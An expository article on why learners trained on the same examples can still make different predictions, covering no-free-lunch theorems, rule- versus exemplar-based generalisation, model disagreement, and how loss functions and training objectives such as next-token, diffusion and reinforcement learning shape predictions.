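# Why learners trained on the same data make different predictions

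## Why the same examples do not settle the next prediction

A learner is anything that turns a set of examples into predictions for new cases. A spam filter, together with its settings, is a learner, and so is a child working out which animals are dogs. Two learners can study the same examples, get them all right, and still make different predictions about the next case. This happens whether the learners are two computer programs, two people, or one of each.

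A learner's training set is the collection of examples used to train it. In the simplest setting, each example pairs an input (a photograph, a sentence, a row of measurements) with a label, such as "cat" or "spam". A loss function scores how bad a prediction is, and training adjusts the learner until the average score is small. The simplest loss function, 0/1 loss, is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. Many learners first convert the input into an internal encoding, called a representation, and compute their prediction from it.

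In-distribution cases are new cases from the same source as the training examples, such as more photographs from the same hospital scanner. Out-of-distribution cases come from a different source, such as a scanner of another make. Engineers usually test a learner on in-distribution cases held back from training. A good score on that test is evidence that the learner will do well on further cases from the same source, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner will do well on cases from a different one.

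### Counting what the examples leave open

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a toy problem in which someone predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes/no features: whether it is hot, whether it is bright in colour and whether it smells. These features allow 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label all eight, and one of them is correct.

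If our taster tries five of the eight bowls, each tasting rules out half of the remaining labellings, so the count falls from 256 to 128, 64, 32, 16 and finally 8. Those 8 are the 2³ ways of labelling the three untried bowls. For each untried bowl, 4 of the remaining labellings make it tasty and 4 do not, the same even split as before the tastings.

Here is one way it could go, with two rules that both fit everything tasted so far.

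| Hot | Bright | Smells | Tasting | "Tasty if hot" | "Tasty if at least two features hold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | not tasty | not tasty | not tasty |
| no | no | yes | not tasty | not tasty | not tasty |
| no | yes | no | not tasty | not tasty | not tasty |
| yes | yes | no | tasty | tasty | tasty |
| yes | yes | yes | tasty | tasty | tasty |
| yes | no | yes | untried | tasty | tasty |
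| yes | no | no | untried | tasty | not tasty |
| no | yes | yes | untried | not tasty | tasty |

A learner that follows the first rule and a learner that follows the second are both right about every bowl tried so far, but they disagree about two of the three untried bowls.

More data rules out more labellings but does not determine the label of any unseen input. With $n$ possible inputs and $m$ distinct labelled ones, $2^{n-m}$ labellings still fit the data, and for each unseen input, half of them give one label and half give the other. Twenty yes/no features already give 1,048,576 possible inputs, so a million distinct labelled examples would still leave $2^{48{,}576}$ labellings.

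To make a prediction, a learner has to favour some of the labellings that fit its data over others. Whatever makes it do so is its inductive bias, which may be an explicit assumption or an accident of design. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains why neither Bayesian nor frequentist statisticians can escape this bias by trying to be neutral. A Bayesian, who starts from a prior probability for every hypothesis, might give equal probability to all $k^n$ ways of assigning $k$ labels to $n$ inputs. The data then eliminate the hypotheses that conflict with them but leave the rest equally probable, so every label for an unseen input still has probability $1/k$. A frequentist has no prior but still introduces a bias by choosing which hypotheses to test and in what order.

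### What the no-free-lunch theorem adds

In the 1990s David Wolpert and, with reference to his work, a second researcher named Schaffer turned this kind of counting into a theorem about learners. Go back to the oatmeal. Whatever a learner predicts for the three untried bowls, it is right about all three under one of the 8 remaining labellings, wrong about one bowl under three of them, wrong about two under another three, and wrong about all three under the last. That averages to an error of one half. The same holds for any training set that leaves something out, so for every learning algorithm $A$

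$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim \text{uniform}}\big[\text{error of } A \text{ on unseen inputs}\big]=\tfrac12 ,$$

where $f$ ranges over all labellings with equal weight, there are two labels, and errors count by 0/1 loss. (Under other loss functions the theorem can fail.)

The count showed that the data do not determine the labels of unseen cases. The theorem adds that, averaged over all possible labellings, no learner predicts those cases better than any other, or better than a coin flip. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) illustrates this with cross-validation, the standard practice of setting aside part of the training data, seeing which of several methods predicts it best, and using that method. Averaged over all labellings, even a scientist who always picks the method that predicts worst does as well as one who uses cross-validation.

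This result depends on the uniform average. Giving every labelling equal weight means assuming that the labels of unseen cases are coin tosses, whatever one has already observed, and nobody could learn anything in such a world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald press this objection and argue that nobody has given a good reason for the assumption. Even without the average, they accept the weaker claim that any learner that takes in only data does badly in some situation where another learner does well, so no single bias is good everywhere.

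Wolpert treats the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool, not as a description of the world. But he thinks his critics need to do more than observe that the world has structure, since a structured world could favour one algorithm as easily as its rival. How well a learner does depends on how well its bias matches the problems it is applied to, and anyone who claims such a match has to argue for it.

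Experiments suggest that real problems and neural networks both tend towards simplicity. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. Almost no strings can be compressed much. The share that a program can shorten by $k$ bits or more is at most $2^{1-k}$, or about one in a million for 21 bits. Yet using trained networks as compressors, the researchers shrank the labels of standard image collections, and of most of the tables they tried, far below the length that random labels would need. This worked even when they used networks designed for images on data about airline delays and advertising clicks, which they had rearranged into picture form.

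Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, had already argued on theoretical grounds that one general bias towards compressible labellings would succeed on all structured problems. Wolpert replies that arguments of this type assume a particular prior and then derive the advantage from it. He is right that this is an assumption, but the data so far support it rather well. A learner also does not need to know the relevant structure beforehand. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) gives a class of structured problems on which neural networks can learn this structure from the training data.

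Structure explains why quite different learners can all do well, but it does not make them agree, because it does not choose between two simple patterns that both fit the examples. "Tasty if hot" and "tasty if at least two features hold" are both simple. Extra examples help only when they separate the candidate patterns. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) describes machines that learned binary addition from short inputs. Those that had practised only on inputs up to length 10 could end up with a rule that matched addition on the sums they had met but departed from it on longer ones. With practice up to length 20, that rule all but disappeared, and the machines added 99.2 to 100% of a set of 100-bit sums exactly.

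### Daxes and feps

One can find out which bias a learner has by training it on data that fit several patterns, then testing it on a case where those patterns predict different answers. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, built a careful version of this test from designs in cognitive psychology. The learner sees coloured shapes with invented names. Green objects are "daxes" and purple ones are "feps", but the learner has to discover that shape is irrelevant. The test item is always a green circle, which never appears in training.

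The experiment contrasts two ways of generalising. A rule-based learner classifies a new item using the fewest features that separate the categories. An exemplar-based learner compares the item with the examples it has seen, on all their features, and chooses the category with the most similar examples. People do both, depending on circumstances. The experiment uses three training conditions to distinguish between the two.

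| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based answer for the green circle | Exemplar-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond = dax; purple circle = fep | either, depending on which feature the learner favours | either, depending on which feature the learner favours |
| Zero shot | green diamond = dax; purple diamond = fep | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond = dax; purple circle = fep; purple diamond = fep | dax | undecided between dax and fep |

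Under cue conflict, colour and shape predict the name equally well in training but predict different names at test. The learner's answer shows which feature they find easier to use, but not whether they rely on rules or exemplars. Dasgupta and colleagues expect people to answer "fep", because people tend to extend names by shape. In the zero-shot condition, the learner has never seen a circle. Colour is the only feature that varies in training and the only one on which the test item resembles a training item, so everyone should answer "dax".

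Partial exposure is the informative condition. The learner has now seen feps of both shapes, so shape cannot be what makes something a fep, and a rule-based learner answers by colour. The purple diamond doesn't help an exemplar-based learner classify a green circle, because the two share neither colour nor shape. The green circle still matches one dax in colour and one fep in shape, so the two labels remain tied.

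Two numbers summarise the behaviour. Write $\text{acc}$ for the share of test items that a learner names correctly, that is, by colour:

$$\text{feature-level bias} = \text{acc}_{\text{cue conflict}} - 0.5, \qquad \text{EvR} = \text{acc}_{\text{zero shot}} - \text{acc}_{\text{partial exposure}} .$$

Feature-level bias runs from −0.5 (the learner always follows the irrelevant feature) to 0.5 (it always follows the relevant one). Exemplar-versus-rule propensity (EvR) is 0 for a pure rule learner. An exemplar learner that favours neither feature would score about 0.5, because it would have perfect accuracy in the zero-shot condition and chance accuracy under partial exposure. The score can be higher when the irrelevant feature is also the easier one.

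The researchers first tried this on points in a plane, with one feature on each axis, so that neither had an advantage. If colour runs left to right and shape runs bottom to top, then under partial exposure the feps form two clusters on the left, one above the other, and the daxes sit at the lower right. The test items appear at the upper right, as far from the daxes below them as from the feps to their left. A linear classifier, which can only divide the plane with a straight line, answered just as it did in the zero-shot condition, so its EvR was zero. A Gaussian process, which predicts from a weighted similarity to the training points, scored high. A small neural network, with one hidden layer of two units, scored in between.

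That ordering (linear model, neural network, Gaussian process) depends on the particular versions compared. The linear model stopped following the rule perfectly when the researchers added the product of the two features as an input, but did so again when they added a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. Gaussian processes became more exemplar-based as the researchers shortened the distance over which points count as similar. Wider neural networks scored higher than narrow ones.

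The effect was large on real data. The team trained a small text network to judge whether film reviews were positive, with the presence of the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. The network's accuracy on the held-out combination was 84% in the zero-shot condition but fell to 30.1% under partial exposure, an EvR of 0.54. Accuracy under cue conflict was 19.7%, so the word was also much easier to learn than the sentiment. Photographs of celebrities produced a similar result. One image network recognised blond men as men 75.1% of the time when its training data contained no blond people, and 60.2% of the time once the data included blond people who were not men. The added photographs lowered its accuracy even though they were correctly labelled and a rule that ignores hair would have fitted them equally well.

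Partial exposure creates a correlation of 0.58 between the irrelevant feature and the label, but this correlation alone does not explain why exemplar-based learners predict poorly. When Dasgupta and colleagues built other training mixtures with the same correlation but different combinations of features, most of the damage went away. A learner's prediction for a new combination depends on which combinations it has already seen, and a single correlation figure does not capture that.

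How a model generalises depends on how it receives the examples and what it learned before, as well as on its design. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the partial-exposure test on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The transformer generalised entirely by rule when the examples had shaped its weights during training. When the examples were supplied in the input instead, the same type of network behaved as a pure exemplar learner. Prior training on sequences that rewarded rule-following made it generalise by rule from such examples too. With examples in the input, a language model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based, while one with 1 billion was hardly rule-based at all.

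### How far two accurate learners can differ

The disagreement rate is the share of cases on which two learners give different answers. For learners $h_1$ and $h_2$ and cases $X$ from some source $D$,

$$\text{Dis}_D(h_1,h_2)=\Pr_{X\sim D}\big[h_1(X)\neq h_2(X)\big].$$

Accuracy limits it. If two learners give different answers to one question, at least one of them is wrong. Every disagreement therefore uses up at least one error, and with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ on the same source

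$$|e_1-e_2|\;\le\;\text{Dis}_D(h_1,h_2)\;\le\; e_1+e_2 .$$

Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate on the same 1,000 in-distribution cases make 50 mistakes each. They never disagree if they make the same mistakes on the same cases, and they disagree on 100 cases if they never both get the same case wrong. Their disagreement rate can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 10%, and equal accuracy alone cannot narrow that range. In practice the rate tends to fall near the middle. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) reports that pairs of image networks trained on the same data with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run) disagreed at a rate close to the error rate of a single network.

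The bound applies only when the error rates come from the same source as the examples being predicted, so in-distribution testing cannot limit disagreement on examples from elsewhere. In the cue conflict example, suppose one learner goes by colour and another by shape. While every example is a green diamond or a purple circle, both have an error rate of zero, and the bound forces them to agree on everything. If green circles and purple diamonds then appear, the learners disagree on every one. Their perfect scores did not rule this out and do not indicate which learner to trust.

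Some regularities have been observed outside the training distribution, although the bound does not imply them. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that, across many changes of source, agreement between models out of distribution rises linearly with their agreement in distribution. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of image and tested them on another, using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Disagreement still roughly matched error for many pairs of styles, though photographs to sketches was one of the exceptions. Their mathematical explanation requires calibration, meaning that a label chosen by 70% of the trained networks, for example, is correct about 70% of the time. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that this condition fails on two out-of-distribution image collections, although agreement still ranked models by accuracy very well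 on both.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well in distribution but behave differently outside it. They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the training data reward the wrong pattern. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so training would push every model toward using it, and all of them would probably fail where the ink is missing. When training is underspecified, the data reward the right pattern and several wrong ones equally, and something as arbitrary as the random seed can determine which one a model learns.

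Related work studies the Rashomon set, which contains all models whose loss lies within a small margin of a reference model's. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, use two measures of its spread. Discrepancy is the highest disagreement rate between the reference and any one model in the set. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one model in the set contradicts the reference. The two can differ widely. If the set consists of the reference and 100 other models, each of which disagrees with the reference on a different 1% of cases, discrepancy is 1% but ambiguity is 100%, because every case has a model that contradicts the reference.

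### Where learners can differ

If the examples do not pick the answer, something else about the learner does. Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest thinking of most standard algorithms as taking two inputs, the data and a model that carries the bias. For tracing disagreements it helps to divide that second input more finely. A trained model $\hat f$ can be written as

$$\hat f=\hat g\circ\hat\phi,\qquad (\hat g,\hat\phi)=\text{Opt}_r\left[\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(g(\phi(x_i)),\,y_i\big)\;\;\text{over}\;\; g\circ\phi\in\mathcal F\right].$$

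The pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ are the $n$ training examples, and two learners with the same material share them. Everything else can vary:

- the loss $\ell$, which fixes what counts as a bad prediction
- the model family $\mathcal F$, the set of patterns the learner can express, together with any built-in preference among them
- the optimiser $\text{Opt}$, the procedure that searches the family for a small loss
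- the random seed $r$, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data
- what the representation $\phi$ encodes about an input, on which the final step $g$ has to rely
- what $\phi$ discards: if it maps two different inputs to the same code, the learner must give them the same answer

The six items on this list can affect one another. In a neural network, training also shapes the representation, so a different loss or seed can change what $\phi$ keeps. Nobody can write down the formula for a person, but people also differ in what they notice and what they count as a mistake. If two runs of a computer program use the same examples and the same setting for every item on the list, they produce the same model and make the same predictions, barring stray differences in the machine's arithmetic.

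## What different loss functions ask a learner to predict

A loss function defines which prediction counts as best. This matters most when the same input can lead to several outcomes, because no prediction is right every time and the learner can only look for the one with the lowest average loss. Two learners that use different loss functions on the same examples can make different predictions even if each minimizes its own average loss exactly.

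Suppose a shop sends five similar parcels to the same town, and they take 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12 days to arrive. A learner given only this information must predict a single number of days, $c$, for the next parcel.

### The best single number

Squared loss is $(y-c)^2$, where $y$ is the actual outcome. The best $c$ is the one at which the slope of the average loss is zero:

$$\frac{d}{dc}\,\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}(y_i-c)^2=-\frac25\sum_{i=1}^{5}(y_i-c)=0 .$$

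The total squared error is smallest when the errors above and below the prediction $c$ cancel out, which makes $c$ the mean, $20/5=4$ days. Squaring gives large errors a lot of weight, so one extreme outcome can move the prediction. If the slowest parcel had taken 22 days, the best prediction would have been 6.

Absolute loss is $|y-c|$. Raising $c$ slightly reduces the loss on every outcome above it and increases the loss on every outcome below it by the same amount. Raising $c$ therefore lowers the total loss while more outcomes lie above it than below, and the total is lowest at the median, 2. The median would still be 2 if the slowest parcel had taken 22 days, or 200.

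Zero-one loss gives no credit for a near miss. The best prediction is the most common outcome (the mode), which is 1 and is right two times in five. Each loss function picks a different winner from the same five parcels:

| Prediction | Average squared loss | Average absolute loss | Average 0/1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mode) | 26.2 | 3.0 | **0.6** |
| 2 (median) | 21.2 | **2.8** | 0.8 |
| 4 (mean) | **17.2** | 3.2 | 0.8 |

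A customer may mind a late parcel more than an early one. Quantile loss allows for this with a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

$$\ell_\tau(y,c)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-c) & \text{if } y\ge c\\ (1-\tau)(c-y) & \text{if } y<c .\end{cases}$$

Raising $c$ by one day now lowers the loss by $\tau$ for each outcome above it and raises it by $1-\tau$ for each outcome below it. These changes cancel when a share $\tau$ of the outcomes lies below $c$. Setting $\tau=0.5$ gives half the absolute loss, so the best prediction is again the median. With $\tau=0.9$, a day late counts nine times as much as a day early. At $c=4$, each extra day lowers the loss by 0.9 on the slowest parcel and raises it by 0.1 on each of the other four, so the total loss keeps falling until $c$ reaches 12.

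Four learners could therefore predict 1, 2, 4 and 12 days without any of them making a mistake. With more detailed inputs, each would repeat its calculation for every kind of parcel, as far as its model allowed. If delivery times were symmetric around a single peak, the mean, median and mode would coincide, and the learners using squared, absolute and 0/1 loss would agree. The learner using quantile loss with $\tau=0.9$ would still predict a longer wait. People may also differ in their loss functions, for example in how much they mind one large miss when aiming at a target.

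### Reporting the whole distribution

A learner can give a probability $q(y)$ for every possible outcome $y$ instead of predicting a single number. The log loss is $-\log q(y)$ for the outcome that occurs. It is small if the learner gave that outcome a high probability, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The average log loss over a set of examples is called cross-entropy, and most classifiers and language models are trained to minimize it.

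If the outcomes really follow a distribution $p$, the expected log loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p}\big[-\log q(y)\big]=\underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{entropy of } p}+\underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)} .$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are, and the learner cannot change it. The other part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far $q$ is from $p$. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the best report is $p$ itself. For the five parcels, that is a probability of 2/5 for one day and 1/5 each for 2, 4 and 12 days. Anyone with this distribution can later work out its mean, median, mode or any quantile.

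A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss, whatever those probabilities are. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected loss. Log loss is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, which applies squared error to probabilities. A loss of $1-q(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the probability reported for the outcome that occurs, is not proper. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain. Under this rule, her expected loss is $0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.42$ if she reports 70% but only 0.3 if she reports 100%, so the rule rewards overconfidence. Under the Brier score, her expected loss is 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.3 if she reports 100%. Under log loss, reporting 100% gives her an infinite expected loss.

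Strictly proper rules all have the same best report, but they can rank wrong reports differently. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening, and one forecaster puts it at 0% while another puts it at 10%. The 0% forecast does better under the Brier score, where its expected loss is only 0.0001 above the minimum, against 0.0081 for the 10% forecast. The 10% forecast does better under log loss, because giving 0% to an event that can happen makes the expected loss infinite. The choice of rule can therefore affect what a learner predicts when its model is too limited to express the true probabilities.

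### When the model cannot fit the truth

KL divergence is not symmetric. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ averages over outcomes drawn from the true distribution $p$, while $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ averages over outcomes drawn from the model $q$. Suppose half the data come from a bell curve centred on −3 and half from one centred on 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the learner must fit a single bell curve to all of them.

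Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the same as minimising log loss on the data. For a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the average log loss is

$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi s^2)+\frac{\mathbb E_{p}\big[(x-m)^2\big]}{2s^2},$$

and this is lowest when $m$ and $s^2$ equal the mean and variance of the data. The mean is 0 and the variance is $1+3^2=10$, so the result is a broad curve centred on the gap between the clusters. It places about a quarter of its probability within 1 of the midpoint, where only about 2% of the data lie. The learner accepts this because leaving out either cluster would cost it far more.

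Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ gives almost the opposite result. Placing probability in the gap now raises the loss sharply, because the true distribution has so little there. Leaving out a cluster raises it only a little, since the loss is averaged only over outcomes that the model produces. The best fit is a narrow curve over one cluster, and because the clusters are mirror images, which one it covers depends on something like where training began.

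| Fitted curve | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: mean 0, variance 10 | **0.46** | 0.94 |
| Narrow: mean 3, variance 1 | 8.31 | **0.69** |

A learner can minimise $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ from examples alone. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ requires a way to score the model's own outputs, such as the rewards used in reinforcement learning.

### When the model can fit every label

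Everything so far depends on the average loss staying above zero. Suppose the learner is also given each parcel's tracking number. No two parcels share one, so a flexible enough model can memorise all five delivery times. Squared, absolute and quantile loss then all reach zero for exactly the same models, those that return the correct time for each of the five tracking numbers. The choice of loss can still affect the prediction for a sixth parcel, but only by changing which of these models the optimiser reaches.

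A classifier's log loss approaches zero as its probabilities for the correct labels approach 1, but never reaches zero, so training can keep making the model more confident. Getting a training label wrong still doesn't lower the loss.

Many modern classifiers are flexible enough to come close to this situation, which helps explain why the choice between cross-entropy and squared error often matters less than one might expect. Cross-entropy had long been the standard choice when Hui and Belkin compared the two in 2020 on text, speech and image tasks. They found that squared error generally did as well or better, with cross-entropy slightly ahead on images. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) then reported accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection of 77.2% for Hui and Belkin's form of squared error and 77.0% for cross-entropy,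 not a significant difference.

By the bound in the previous section, though, two networks with those scores could disagree on anything from 0.2% to 45.8% of the photographs.

### Next words and hidden words

Some loss is unavoidable when a language model predicts new text, because many different words can follow the same opening. But a model trained many times on a limited text can memorise which words came next. Training on limited text is therefore a good way to compare objectives.

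Most language models are autoregressive, which means that they predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. A masked diffusion model trains on text in which a random share of the tokens is hidden, and predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To write, it starts with everything hidden and fills in the text over several steps. The two training losses are

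$$\mathcal L_{\text{next}}=-\sum_{j}\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j}),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{masked}}=-\,\mathbb E_{r,\tilde x}\Big[\frac1r\sum_{j\,\text{hidden}}\log p(x_j\mid \tilde x)\Big].$$

Here $x_{<j}$ is everything before token $j$, $r$ is the share of tokens to hide, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and $\tilde x$ is the text with those tokens hidden. Both losses are forms of log loss, and a model that assigned every text its true probability would do as well as possible on both. But they train a model to make different predictions from the same sentence. For "the dog chased the cat", next-token training includes predicting "chased" from "the dog", while masked training might also include predicting "dog" from the rest of the sentence. The sentence has 5 openings to predict from, counting the empty one, but $2^5=32$ patterns of hidden and visible words.

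Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 next-token models and 100 diffusion models on the same samples of 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of English web text. The models had between 7 million and 2.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and were trained for up to 800 passes over the text. After a single pass over 100 million tokens, at the model size that earlier work recommended for it, the next-token loss was 7.07 and the diffusion loss was 10.65. With many passes the order reversed. The best next-token model reached 3.71 after 50 passes and then began to overfit, meaning that its loss on new text rose as it memorised the training text. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and had still not overfitted.

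The diffusion model, which had the lower loss, also did better on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. On multiple-choice science questions, for example, it scored 68.7%, while the next-token model scored 58.1%. The computation needed for diffusion to overtake next-token training grew in proportion to the number of unique tokens raised to the power 2.17, so doubling the unique text required about 4.5 times as much computation.

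Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, saw the same crossover at a larger scale. They trained models with a billion parameters on 96 billion tokens, counting repeats. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as a next-token model trained on 1.5 billion.

These experiments used the same data but changed more than the objective. A next-token model has to use causal attention, which hides later tokens from it, while the diffusion models could look in both directions. To look for the cause, Prabhudesai and colleagues kept next-token training but showed the model each text in several orders, the usual one plus random rearrangements. The loss fell as they added orders, and with 16 it came close to the diffusion models' loss. Hiding some input tokens or randomly dropping attention connections did not help. They concluded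 that diffusion gains from predicting tokens in many orders.

### Objective or regularisation?

Other researchers have challenged that conclusion. A next-token model that overfits may just need more regularisation, which is any change to training that discourages memorisation. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), Gao, Luo and colleagues trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. Plain next-token training averaged 46.8% on six tests, and full diffusion averaged 48.1%. Keeping the next-token loss but hiding input tokens, as diffusion does, raised the average to 48.0%, so hiding tokens accounted for nearly all of diffusion's gain. Next-token training with dropout, which switches off random units in the network during training, averaged 51.3%, the highest of the four.

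This conflicts with Prabhudesai and colleagues' finding that hiding tokens did not help. The two teams hid tokens differently and trained on different amounts of text, which may partly explain the conflict. Ni and colleagues also found that noise and dropout improved next-token models but did not close the gap.

The most direct challenge comes from Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They point out that the earlier comparisons used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model. Weight decay pulls a network's weights towards zero throughout training, and the best values for the next-token models in this comparison turned out to be 8 to 16 times as high. Xu and colleagues retrained both kinds of model with these stronger settings on 100 million unique tokens:

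| Parameters | Next-token, decay 0.1 | Diffusion, decay 0.1 | Next-token, strong decay | Diffusion, strong decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.47 | 3.58 |
| 257 million | 3.88 | 3.60 | 3.42 | 3.48 |
| 664 million | 3.82 | 3.68 | 3.37 | 3.39 |

With weak weight decay, diffusion models have a lower log loss than next-token models at every size. With strong weight decay, both improve and their losses are nearly equal. Next-token training keeps a small lead, but it isn't reliable because the figure reported for a diffusion model is only an upper bound, so its actual loss could be lower. The learning rate and number of passes were also tuned for next-token training, while the diffusion models received only the new weight decay.

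Using a bound instead of the exact loss can considerably change how diffusion compares with next-token training. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, studied training limited by computation rather than text. Judged by the usual bound, full-sequence diffusion needed 17.8 times as much computation as next-token training to reach the same loss. The figure fell to 12.8 when they calculated the exact loss of the same trained models, using the order in which the models actually fill in text.

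The rest of the gap shrank as the task became more like next-token prediction. Block diffusion processes text from left to right in short blocks and hides tokens only within the current block. It needed 9.6 times the computation of next-token training with blocks of 32 tokens and 4.1 times with blocks of 4, or 3.0 times with blocks of 4 and a network design that takes less computation to train.

So a large part of the reported advantage of diffusion on limited text seems to have come from weak regularisation of the models it was compared with. The objective can still matter, though. Xu and colleagues took models that already had strong weight decay and added a second next-token loss, computed on a partly hidden copy of each text. Loss on new text fell at every model size and with every random seed they tried, going from 3.347 to 3.317 at 1.4 billion parameters. They estimate that the added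 loss helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Their comparison doesn't settle what would happen at the scale of Ni and colleagues' experiments, which used up to 10 billion unique tokens in their largest runs on limited text.

### A question that training never posed

Learners with similar average loss can still differ greatly on particular questions. Language models trained to predict the next token often learn a fact in one direction only. After learning that "A is B", they may be unable to answer who or what B is, which is known as the reversal curse.

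In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested whether models can reverse a fact they have seen in only one direction. They invented a world of 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with a reverse form. Most facts appeared in both directions in training, so the models could learn that the relations were reversible. For 200 facts, the models saw only the forward form, "A > B", and at test had to complete "B < …". A model trained from scratch on next-token prediction scored close to 0%, while one trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides scored 100%.

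The model that filled in hidden words also had a different attention pattern, so this comparison alone does not isolate the effect of the objective. The researchers also trained a third model that kept causal attention and next-token prediction, but they placed a partly hidden copy of each fact before the full version. This model scored 99.5%.

What each model was trained to predict explains much of this. Next-token training on "A > B" includes predicting B from A but never A from B, whereas training with A hidden does include predicting A from B. When Coda-Forno and colleagues stopped hiding A and hid only the other parts, accuracy on the reverse question fell to 0%. They found the same pattern in pretrained models on more natural sentences, although those models differed in size (340 million and 4 billion parameters) and in their earlier training.

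Filling the gap in "… > B" is a different task from completing "B < …", so practice at predicting A from B may not be the whole explanation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to weights that both tasks share. Under the assumptions of the analysis, a training step that lowers the loss on the forward statement changes these weights in a way that also lowers the loss on the reverse one. Experiments with a one-layer network and with large diffusion models showed the predicted patterns.

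### Copying answers and earning rewards

After a language model has learned from general text, developers usually train it further on particular tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. If $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the two losses in their simplest form are

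$$\mathcal L_{\text{fine-tuning}}=-\log \pi(y^{*}\mid x),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{RL}}=-\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big],$$

where $y^*$ is the example answer and $r$ is the reward. Suppose the task is to make 24 from four sixes. If the example answer is $6+6+6+6$, fine-tuning lowers the probability of $6\times6-6-6$, even though it is also correct. A reward for reaching 24 treats the two alike.

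Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared the methods on a card game of this kind and on street navigation. They fine-tuned a model with 11 billion parameters, then trained it further with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal computation. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training. At test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. In the navigation task, the model trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with relative ones such as "left". Each task had a text version and a version with images.

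| Task under the new rule | Before further training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card figures are shares of games solved, and the navigation figures are shares of correct single steps. Reinforcement learning improved every result, and fine-tuning made every result worse. But the gains on cards were small, and in the image version of navigation neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes under the new rule. When only the appearance of the cards changed, from black suits in training to red suits in testing, reinforcement learning raised the share of games solved from 23.6% to 41.2%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 13.7%.

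Neither loss formula explains these results by itself. A model that ignored the rule in the prompt and always counted a king as 10 could score perfectly in training under either method. Both objectives left open how a model would handle the new rule, and models trained in the two ways handled it differently.

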